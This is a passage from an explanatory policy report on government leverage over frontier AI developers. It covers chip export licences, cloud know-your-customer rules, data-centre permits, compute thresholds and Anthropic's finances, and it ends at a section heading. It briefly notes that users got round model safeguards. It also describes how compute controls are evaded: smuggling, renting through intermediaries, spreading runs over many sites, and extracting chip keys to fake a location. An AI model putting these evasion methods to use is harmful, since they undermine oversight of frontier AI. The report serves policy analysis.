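# Government leverage over frontier AI developers through compute, safety standards and incident response

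## What governments control and what developers control

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Most are American: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes Grok. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Governments want these companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, report accidents and stop when something goes wrong. Whether a government can make them do so depends largely on its control over things they cannot operate without.

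Engineers train a model by feeding a neural network enormous amounts of text, code and images. Over weeks or months, many thousands of specialised chips adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts this material well. In a later stage, the model practises tasks such as writing software, and the training process rewards good attempts. The developer then tests the model for usefulness and for abilities that could do harm, such as breaking into computer networks. The developer's own staff are often using the model by this point, so a rule that applies only from public release would miss this earlier use.

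Most American developers keep the weights on servers they own or rent, and sell access over the internet, so they can restrict or withdraw a model after release. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run or alter the model, and nobody can withdraw it. Either way, running a model also takes chips every time a user sends a request.

A few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design those chips, and the most advanced factories that make them are in Taiwan. The chips sit in data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and developers rent much of that capacity from cloud companies. Anthropic disclosed its finances in autumn 2026, before it sold shares to the public. It spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than half of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue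 surge, massive losses*. It has also promised more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, and must pay much of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* puts Google's share at about $114.5 billion and Amazon's at $110 billion or more. Both companies are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders, so some of the money they invest returns to them as payment for computing.

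Businesses provide most of the revenue and pay by the amount of text the model processes. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to the prospectus, as cited in the news report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

### The companies in figures

Press reports mix booked revenue with run rates. A run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. Nobody audits it, and for a company growing this fast it can be many times the revenue in the last annual accounts.

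Anthropic is the best-documented case. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. US securities rules require an independent auditor to examine the annual accounts in an IPO prospectus, but not half-year figures, so the $16.3 billion that Financial Express gives for January to June 2026 is slightly less reliable. A news story on the aggregator HeadTopics, *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*, gives $17 billion for the third quarter. That is an annual run rate of $68 billion, about fifteen times Anthropic's revenue in 2025, its last full year. Both are legitimate measures, but a penalty set as a share of annual turnover would differ greatly depending on which was used.

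OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. An unnamed source told Reuters that OpenAI, which was raising money at the time, told investors in October 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Google, Meta and SpaceX report on much wider businesses, so their frontier AI work is hard to isolate.

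The sums invested are easier to establish. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it and some existing shareholders were selling 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total above $107 billion, counting about $26 billion of planned private placements to buyers including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Paypers put the company's market value after one day of trading at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares that could still be issued under staff options and similar rights.

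Anthropic's reported loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is a poor guide to its financial health because about $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge. The charge arose because notes and other instruments that can turn into shares gained value as the company's valuation rose. The operating loss was $693 million, and Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

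### When a government has leverage

Leverage is a government's ability to change a developer's conduct by granting, withholding or threatening something the developer needs. A threat to withhold something works only if the government can withhold it and will accept the consequences, and the developer cannot replace it. A government with complete control over an input therefore has little leverage if it will plainly never use that control, or if the developer can buy the same input across the border.

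In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concerns that users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so on 12 June it cut off everybody. About a hundred approved American organisations and agencies got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the government lifted the restrictions four days later, though not for Mythos users outside the US. This chronology comes from Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with lawyers at the American firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore. The government could withhold permission to offer the models, and Anthropic had no substitute for that permission. The disruption to American companies and public agencies, which lost access under a measure aimed at foreigners, may well explain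 why the order lasted less than three weeks.

| What the developer needs | Can a government withhold it? | What does withholding cost the government? | Can the developer replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The US can refuse export licences; stopping sales at home would take other powers | Lost sales for its chipmakers, and a reason for rivals to build their own | Slowly: few firms design or make such chips |
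| Data-centre power | Yes, through planning consent and grid connections, mainly for new sites | Lost investment, which a neighbouring region may collect | Partly, with sites elsewhere or its own generators |
| Market access | Yes, where a statute allows it | Local firms lose tools that their competitors keep | Hardly, for a market the size of the EU; easily, for a small country |
| Government contracts | Yes, often quickly | Agencies lose a working system and must switch | Mostly, if businesses supply the bulk of its revenue |
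| Legal permission | Only where the law requires permission or grants an emergency power | Disruption for users, and probably a court case | No, short of moving its operations or customers abroad |
| Publicity | Yes: it can publish bad test results or refuse a good verdict | Little money, but developers may stop volunteering access | Not quickly, if customers care about the verdict |

Control over chips may be a government's strongest leverage over foreign developers, but it is weaker over domestic ones because export controls apply to chips that cross a border. An American company filling a data centre in Texas, for example, needs no export licence. Governments can also adjust some controls more finely than others. A government won't cut the power to a data centre over a late safety report, so it needs a smaller threat to get reports on time.

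### Where each government stands

Six public bodies come up again and again in dealings with frontier developers:

- The US Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips and other controlled technology.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside that department, tests models under voluntary agreements. Its new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
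- The White House Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal policy on AI and reports to the president and his chief of staff.
- The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's technology department, tests frontier models and studies their safeguards.
- California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents under state law.

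In an executive order of 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* lists its four leaders as director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They have 120 days to report on risks and on the proper federal role.

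The United States has the most leverage but has been reluctant to use it. Most of the leading developers are subject to its law, as are Nvidia and the big cloud companies. The Trump administration at first placed fairly few restrictions on them. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets two directives of June 2026 as a turn towards caution. But one of them, an executive order, only set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to new models 30 days before wider release. According to Slaughter and May's interviewees, the administration had planned on 90 days but shortened the period to meet industry's concerns. The underlying worry, in Clayton's words, is that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026).

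Congress has passed no general AI law. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that none of the bills for mandatory audits, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms has become law, while California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have made their own rules. Some investors think the federal government may follow. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* listed a possible crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027 among the worries around the share sale.

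Publicity is the one form of leverage Washington could use at almost no cost, but it has mostly stopped using it. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* says that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, which is a slight overstatement because NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, has released CAISSI guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. In August, Congress began asking about reports on how safely particular models behave. Such reports could hurt a developer like Anthropic, because many of its large clients can leave quickly. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many large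 clients have no long-term contract, according to the company's prospectus, as summarised in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

The European Union hosts few frontier developers, and its leverage comes from its market. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine a developer and, as a last resort, to restrict a model's sale. Restricting sales would hurt European users and could also cause a dispute with Washington. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the center's official tasks.

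Britain has no frontier AI statute, so a developer can decline testing by AISI without breaking any law aimed at frontier models. Developers may still want AISI's skilled scrutiny for their own reasons.

China has direct authority over its own developers but hardly any over OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not offer their services there. When Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026, CAISI could assess the model without Z.ai's cooperation, but no government could have recalled the weights.

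Countries that only use the models have the least leverage. They can deny a developer access to their market, but the developer may not mind losing it. The June order showed that Washington can cut off these countries' access to the models. Slaughter and May's interviewees consider a cutoff a practical risk for any company that runs critical operations on a single American provider, and they advise contingency plans.

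### What developers hold

Only the developer sees all of its model's training records, internal tests and unreleased versions. This matters more as models become agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the flight was booked can miss a serious mistake along the way, so the tester has to see every step. Outside evaluators see only what the company shows them, and the company can stop using them. Suppliers are sometimes a better source of information. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and provides it with cloud computing, reportedly took its own concerns about Mythos to the US government. Its point of contact there was the Treasury secretary, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

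Governments have far less money and far fewer staff than frontier AI developers. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the rate of early 2026, Anthropic spends $10 million on computing in about five hours. CAISI's last permanent director resigned after a few months and has not been permanently replaced. His predecessor left within days of being hired. A government in this position will often have to ask a company to explain its own test results.

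Cash also protects developers, but more against fines than against interruptions. Anthropic had $131.7 billion before the share sale, enough to pay a large fine or fight it in court for years. An interruption would stop revenue while the company still owed payments for computing capacity. Pressure through shareholders looks weak at Anthropic, because a single special share directed by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on key matters, according to Daily Sabah.

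Governments also buy AI, and some are coming to depend on it. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs American national security agencies to adopt AI faster, including the best commercial models, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The memorandum also tells agencies to get access to models from several vendors, which MyChesCo's *Trump Orders Faster AI Deployment Across U.S. Military, Intelligence Agencies* presents as a way to rely less on any one of them. That should make it easier to drop a single company, but it helps much less against the industry as a whole. When the White House called in the signatories of its voluntary safety accord on 3 December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) listed six: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a dispute involved all of them at once, the agencies would have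 almost no other vendors to switch to.

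## Controlling access to chips, data centres and cloud computing

Governments can also act further up the supply chain, by controlling access to the computing power that the whole industry depends on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for this. Nineteen people wrote the paper, five of them at OpenAI, and they disagreed about which measures would be wise. They all started by comparing the data, algorithms, skilled people and compute that go into a model. Anyone can copy data or a published algorithm for almost nothing, and no government can recall the copies. But a chip is a physical object that few companies can make, and nobody else can use it while one user has its full capacity.

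The paper argues that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. Events since 2024 have strengthened some of these claims and weakened others.

Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts, the largest class, existed in 2023. Many more are coming, but governments can count them. The Texas grid operator questioned 465 data-centre projects in 2026 and had answers from 93% of them by early November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Governments can use such a count to identify where someone could train a frontier model, but they need other information to tell whether anyone is doing so.

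Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, but this helps a government only if the holder cooperates. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted chip sales to China, and Chinese companies rented time on chips in Southeast Asia (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, National Law Review, 2026).

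Compute is still easy to measure, since a regulator can count chips and look up their speed. But the amount of compute is a weaker guide to danger each year, because better algorithms achieve the same capabilities with fewer operations. Sastry and colleagues expected this, but argued that the most capable models would still come from the few companies with the most compute, so regulators could still reach those companies. Older capabilities gradually become available to developers with too little compute for regulators to reach.

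The supply chain is still narrow. When the paper appeared, one Dutch company, ASML, made all the machines that print the finest chip patterns, TSMC in Taiwan made most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre graphics processors. But a company's dominance gives its government little leverage over buyers who are willing to go without its products. In 2026, Beijing restricted imports of chips that Washington had agreed to sell, to push Chinese companies towards domestic processors.

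Sastry and colleagues saw three uses for government control over compute: visibility into who is building what, allocation of chips towards some projects and away from others, and enforcement, for instance by cutting off a company that breaks the rules. They wanted governments to look at training as well as use, because a finished model runs on far fewer chips than it took to train, which makes stolen or published copies very hard to find.

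### What a regulator can see of one training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the run takes 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. The table below assumes that the chips are rented and that each has a rated peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

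| Quantity | Value in the example | Who can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | The seller and the data centre; a regulator, if either must report |
| Power draw | About 150 megawatts | The grid operator; outsiders can estimate it from the site |
| Peak speed of each chip | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Anyone, from the maker's specifications |
| Chip-hours rented | About 347 million | The cloud provider, which bills for them, and the developer |
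| Sustained speed of each chip | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | The developer; the provider can estimate it |
| Share of the chips working on this run | All of them | The developer; the provider may infer it from network traffic |
| Training data, methods and the model's abilities | Not a compute figure | The developer |

A regulator that knows the number of chips, their peak speed and the rental period still has to guess what fraction of that speed they averaged. If it was between 30% and 50%, the total lies between 3.8 × 10²⁶ and 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If half of the chips were serving customers throughout, the total is half as large. An outside estimate this imprecise can identify the companies at the frontier, but it would be poor evidence in a dispute over whether one model had crossed a legal threshold.

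A better reason to involve the provider is that it could give the government early notice. This run passes 10²⁶ FLOP after about 29 days. If the provider had to report the run at that point, the government would have almost four months' notice before training ended, and longer before any public release.

### Chip export licences

An American company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to China must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control arm of the Commerce Department. BIS considers the chip's performance, the buyer, the destination and the likely use. It used to presume refusal for Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the Blackwell line, but in January 2026 it began deciding case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity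 that American customers receive, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening. The US government also collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the United States.

Saif Khan, a technology official in the Biden White House, estimated that the rule would let about two million such chips into China, as much compute as a typical American frontier developer then owned (The News International, *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*). By 11 May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, almost nine times as many as in the worked example's cluster, according to licensing records cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then. Chinese firms had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, a source said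 in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

Nvidia booked $2.4 billion in sales of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong at the time, awaiting permission to enter mainland China. So the American licence, which had taken months of lobbying to obtain, was not the main obstacle to these sales for much of the year.

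Congress wants a larger role in chip export decisions. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, over the objections of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. That version would let Congress block a licence by joint resolution (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The White House later supplied language on Chinese use of overseas data centres but had not endorsed the bill by November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). A December version would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), whereas the draft that lawmakers circulated in November contained a permanent ban, according to Lau and colleagues.

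A companion bill, the Match Act, covers chipmaking machines, many of which come from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, outside Washington's direct authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) says that the bill, as introduced in April, gave allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign products that contain American technology. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has a reason to resist.

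By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include both bills and the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on that bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### Tracking chips after they leave

A licence does little good if nobody knows where the chip ends up. The Chip Security Act is meant to deal with this, but accounts differ on what it requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a press release from a House committee, describes mandatory location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the same version compelled neither location tracking nor remote shutdown, and would accept companies' existing security practices. According to Eastland, the December text would have Commerce require either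 location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory monitoring could mean little more than a periodic count that relies on the owner's honesty.

In one well-known design for tracking a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within four milliseconds means that the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away than it is, but cannot speed it up. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to extract the key, because otherwise the reply would arrive late or not at all.

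An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but at the end of November Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for American audits. It is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. But software is easier to tamper with than hardware, and Nvidia and its customers both profit from the sales that the audits would examine.

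Sastry and colleagues discuss hardware controls that would go further. A chip could carry a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop if the licence expires. Chips could also block very large jobs until several parties approve them with cryptographic signatures. The paper calls these ideas highly speculative and warns that hackers could use a remote off-switch to attack the computing infrastructure. Reports on the three bills in Congress do not indicate that any of them would require either mechanism.

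### Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out AI chips should have to establish who their customers are, as banks do. Providers would verify the identity of every customer above a compute threshold, keep records, look for fraud and report high-risk customers to the Commerce Department. Because providers already bill by the chip-hour, they could calculate a customer's total compute use without inspecting its code or data.

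Egan and Heim argued that renting out computing power through the cloud gives a government finer control than exporting chips. A cloud provider can restrict or cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they thought would drive those customers to build or find computing power elsewhere.

An executive order of October 2023 called for identity checks on foreign users of American cloud services, and for companies to report their large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The customer checks that Commerce introduced on 19 November 2026 come from export law instead, and are stricter towards China than anything Egan and Heim had in mind. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set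 amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or about twenty other restricted countries. Four duties follow, which law firms have described in some detail:

- Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to restricted companies. If the centre will not or cannot answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
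- They must also look past the direct customer, because the rule covers anyone who trains or provides models for a restricted company, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.
- Chips already in place can need a new authorisation if their use changes, so the duty falls on data-centre operators too, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
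- Operators already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a BIS measure based on a chip's peak speed. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed in the worked example, 750 chips would take about 53 years to complete the run, so the rule reaches customers far below the frontier. It exempts chips that only run recommendation systems, such as those in online shops. The same chips can train a language model, so BIS will depend on exporters to describe the use truthfully.

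The rule may not survive a court challenge in full. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, because nothing moves to the customer. It also urged Congress to pass a bill giving it authority over remote access, but Congress did not pass it. WilmerHale concludes that the statutory basis for parts of the rule is unclear. BIS now maintains that some rentals of computing capacity had been illegal since 2023, which will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice. The AI Overwatch Act's provisions on remote access could give the rule a firmer legal basis.

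These checks require the provider to find out who owns the customer, not whether its training run is safe. An American company could rent 100,000 chips in Virginia for a reckless training run without triggering any of them. Requiring safety checks would take a different statute. Sastry and colleagues sketch one in which a developer must submit audit results before a provider may sell it large amounts of compute. They would leave the decision to regulators, because providers have a profit motive to approve the sale. That motive is stronger when the provider also owns shares in the developer, as Google and Amazon do in Anthropic.

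### Power and planning approval

Data centres also need electricity and building permits, which local and state authorities control. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data-centre project seeking a grid connection and barred them all from moving forward until the audit was finished. According to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026), requests for new power had reached 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. That would supply more than 2,800 clusters like the one in the example, so many of the requests are probably speculative. The audit also covered water, tax incentives and effects on neighbours. According to Utility Dive, Abbott wrote that any project that failed to comply "must be denied". New York had halted new approvals in July for up to a year.

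In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. The extension affects developers that burn gas on site, which can avoid the queue for the grid but still need an air-pollution permit. Some construction permits were issued anyway. The environmental agency suspended them, shut down its automated filing system and asked for paper applications.

The agency resumed its reviews in November, before the grid operator had published its findings. One early permit went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until legislators wrote stricter rules. She takes office in January 2027.

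Texas showed that a state can stop new projects within days and without a new statute. But this power is a crude way to influence AI safety. It doesn't affect existing clusters, and the officials who hold it know about power lines and air quality rather than AI. If they refused a grid connection because of a poor safety report, the developer could argue in court that they had used their powers for the wrong purpose.

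### Public compute on conditions

Governments can also offer computing power and attach conditions to it. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme that gives researchers computing capacity. An agency could require recipients to test their models for dangerous abilities, share the results or work on a public problem such as disease. It would check each application, then check how the recipient used the computing power, and could end access if the recipient broke the conditions. That is an advantage over a cash grant, which is hard to recover once spent. However, Sastry and colleagues note that many economists generally prefer cash because recipients can spend it on what they need most.

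Conditions on public compute bind only those who choose to use it. Universities and small companies may want it badly, but an offer the size of a research grant would matter little to a developer with Anthropic's computing budget. Governments would have to pool their money to offer enough compute to influence frontier developers. Sastry and colleagues discuss a joint project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, in which countries would share a very large cluster and could pause its work if one of them raised a safety concern. They also note that there is no agreement on how to govern such a body, and that it would concentrate an unusual amount of power.

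### Why the controls bind foreign rivals more

Export controls do not apply to chips that an American developer buys for use in the United States, and the 2026 rules also favour American companies abroad. Exporting chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. The H200 policy also forbids exports that would reduce supplies to American customers. Export controls may therefore make chips easier for American developers to get.

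A government could still use export permission to influence a domestic company that wants to build overseas. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, companies with a general authorisation to build data centres abroad would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and to report to BIS, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The US government could have added safety conditions to the same authorisation. It never enforced the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

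No US or EU law appears to let a government deny compute to a domestic developer for breaching a safety duty. The closest US statute is the Defense Production Act. Sastry and colleagues note that the Pentagon can use it to place orders that suppliers must fill before any others. Large enough orders could leave a developer short of new chips, but they must serve national defence, and the act contains no penalty for failing to file a safety report. The EU's AI Act uses training compute to decide which models face extra duties. The Commission can fine a developer and restrict sales of its model, but the act gives it no power to order a cloud company to stop serving the developer.

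### Ways round the controls

Smuggling is the oldest way to evade chip export controls. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips to China. ZDNet Korea identifies one defendant as a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. An indictment from November 2025 alleged a smuggling route through Thailand and Malaysia. These charges are not convictions. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, to its Entity List, along with six other companies from the region. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them controlled goods. According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times had reported that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling.

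If a chip costs about $30,000, a billion dollars buys some 33,000 of them, a third of the cluster in the example. Smuggling on the alleged scale could therefore supply a serious training project. The Senate has passed a bill that would give informants 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The rewards seem a sensible use of money for an agency that has to track small chips through several countries.

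Remote rental requires no smuggling, and before November 2026 it also looked legal, which probably made it the more attractive route. The new rule makes it riskier, but a Chinese company can still rent through a chain of intermediaries, leaving the supplier to identify the real customer from documents the intermediaries provide. Commerce has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and has threatened them with import restrictions.

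Spreading a run over several sites gives a developer only limited help in evading these controls. If the developer in the example divided its chips equally among four providers, each would still bill for about 87 million chip-hours, which would stand out in any provider's accounts. To stay below the November limit at each site, a restricted company would need at least 134 sites. The rule also adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share work, but somebody has to discover the link. Better methods of training over slow connections would also make it more practical to use many small sites. Sastry and colleagues listed such methods as a long-run threat to compute controls.

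A know-your-customer rule has a more immediate gap when a developer owns its data centres. Google, for example, needs no outside cloud company, so it would be checking itself. Egan and Heim suggested that large companies might have to monitor and record their internal use under the same scheme. Regulators could compare those records with chip sales and electricity use, but they would still lack an independent cloud company's records of what the developer used.

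The last difficulty is that developers also use a great deal of compute to run finished models. Sastry and colleagues observe that serving all of a model's users generally takes many times the compute of training it. A regulator who sees 100,000 chips in use therefore cannot assume that they are training a model. Network traffic can help distinguish the two uses, since a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site. This method may be becoming less reliable, because in the later stage of training, when a model practises tasks, the chips spend much of their time running the model.

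The same trend could strengthen enforcement, because cutting off the compute that runs models is a stronger threat to a commercial developer than cutting off the compute that trains them. A developer that lost its training chips could keep selling its current model for months, but if it lost the chips that serve customers, its revenue would fall the same day. A government would first need a legislature to create the power to do this, and using it would also hurt customers, as Anthropic's withdrawal of its models did in June.

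### The case against compute controls

Nvidia's most forceful objection is that controls hand its Chinese customers to Chinese competitors, so the United States loses both income and influence. The company once held about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, and China provided 13% of its revenue. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, responded that the rule would not affect total revenue because other buyers were already waiting for the chips. Both statements come from The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

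Kress's answer undermines the case for a large short-term loss, but Chinese chipmakers may still grow stronger under export controls. The H200 episode is awkward for Nvidia's side on this point, because China promoted domestic chips even after the United States relaxed its controls. China's leaders may want independence whatever the United States sells them, in which case exports would give the United States less influence than Nvidia hoped. But years of American restrictions are a good reason for China to want that independence, and one year of relaxed controls may have come too late to change the policy.

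Compliance also costs money, because data centres in Malaysia or Brazil must collect ownership records on customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold that looks high at first may cover much of the industry as normal use grows. They recommend excluding consumer hardware and small clusters, and reviewing the controls regularly. A limit of 750 chips is hard to reconcile with that advice if the aim is to catch frontier training, though it makes more sense as a way to deny China computing power in general.

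Another concern is surveillance. A list of who is renting how much compute would reveal companies' plans to anyone who obtained it. Foreign spies would want it, and competitors might hire officials who had read it. The usual reply is that the provider already has this information in its billing system, and that a regulator needs only totals, not the content of anybody's work. This is persuasive for records of chip-hours, but less so for proposals to inspect what the chips are computing, because methods of doing so that protect trade secrets are still at the research stage.

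The objection with the most evidence behind it in 2026 is that controls on compute would give the government too much power. Officials can grant or refuse export licences case by case, which makes the licences valuable, and the government has begun to charge for them. Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*, and the 25% tariff on the H200 followed. Companies can also influence the government. The Times reported that Commerce's Megaspeed investigation went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents; a Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure. In November President Trump personally pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang,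 who had resigned. The president's involvement in both Nvidia's export licences and its choice of chief executive weakens the case for giving his office control over every developer's compute.

Supporters respond by proposing procedural safeguards: published criteria, appeals, and a legislature that can overrule the executive. The AI Overwatch Act, for example, would let Congress veto licences. This would restrain a president who wanted to approve too much, but it would not protect a developer whose licence the president had refused for political reasons.

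Even a fair and well-run system would miss some dangerous models. Sastry and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes with superhuman accuracy but took far less compute to train than general-purpose models. Someone could train a specialised model for a harmful purpose with similarly little compute and stay far below a limit designed for frontier developers.

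## Writing safety standards and deciding whom they cover

Most drafters of safety laws have used training compute to decide which developers to cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", which subjects it to the act's strictest duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in the worked example above would pass the European threshold on its third day and the Californian one after about a month.

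Compute thresholds are attractive for practical reasons. Developers budget for compute long before training starts, so they know by then which laws will apply. Regulators can roughly check a developer's figure, and nobody has to agree first on what makes a model dangerous.

### How a fixed threshold wears out

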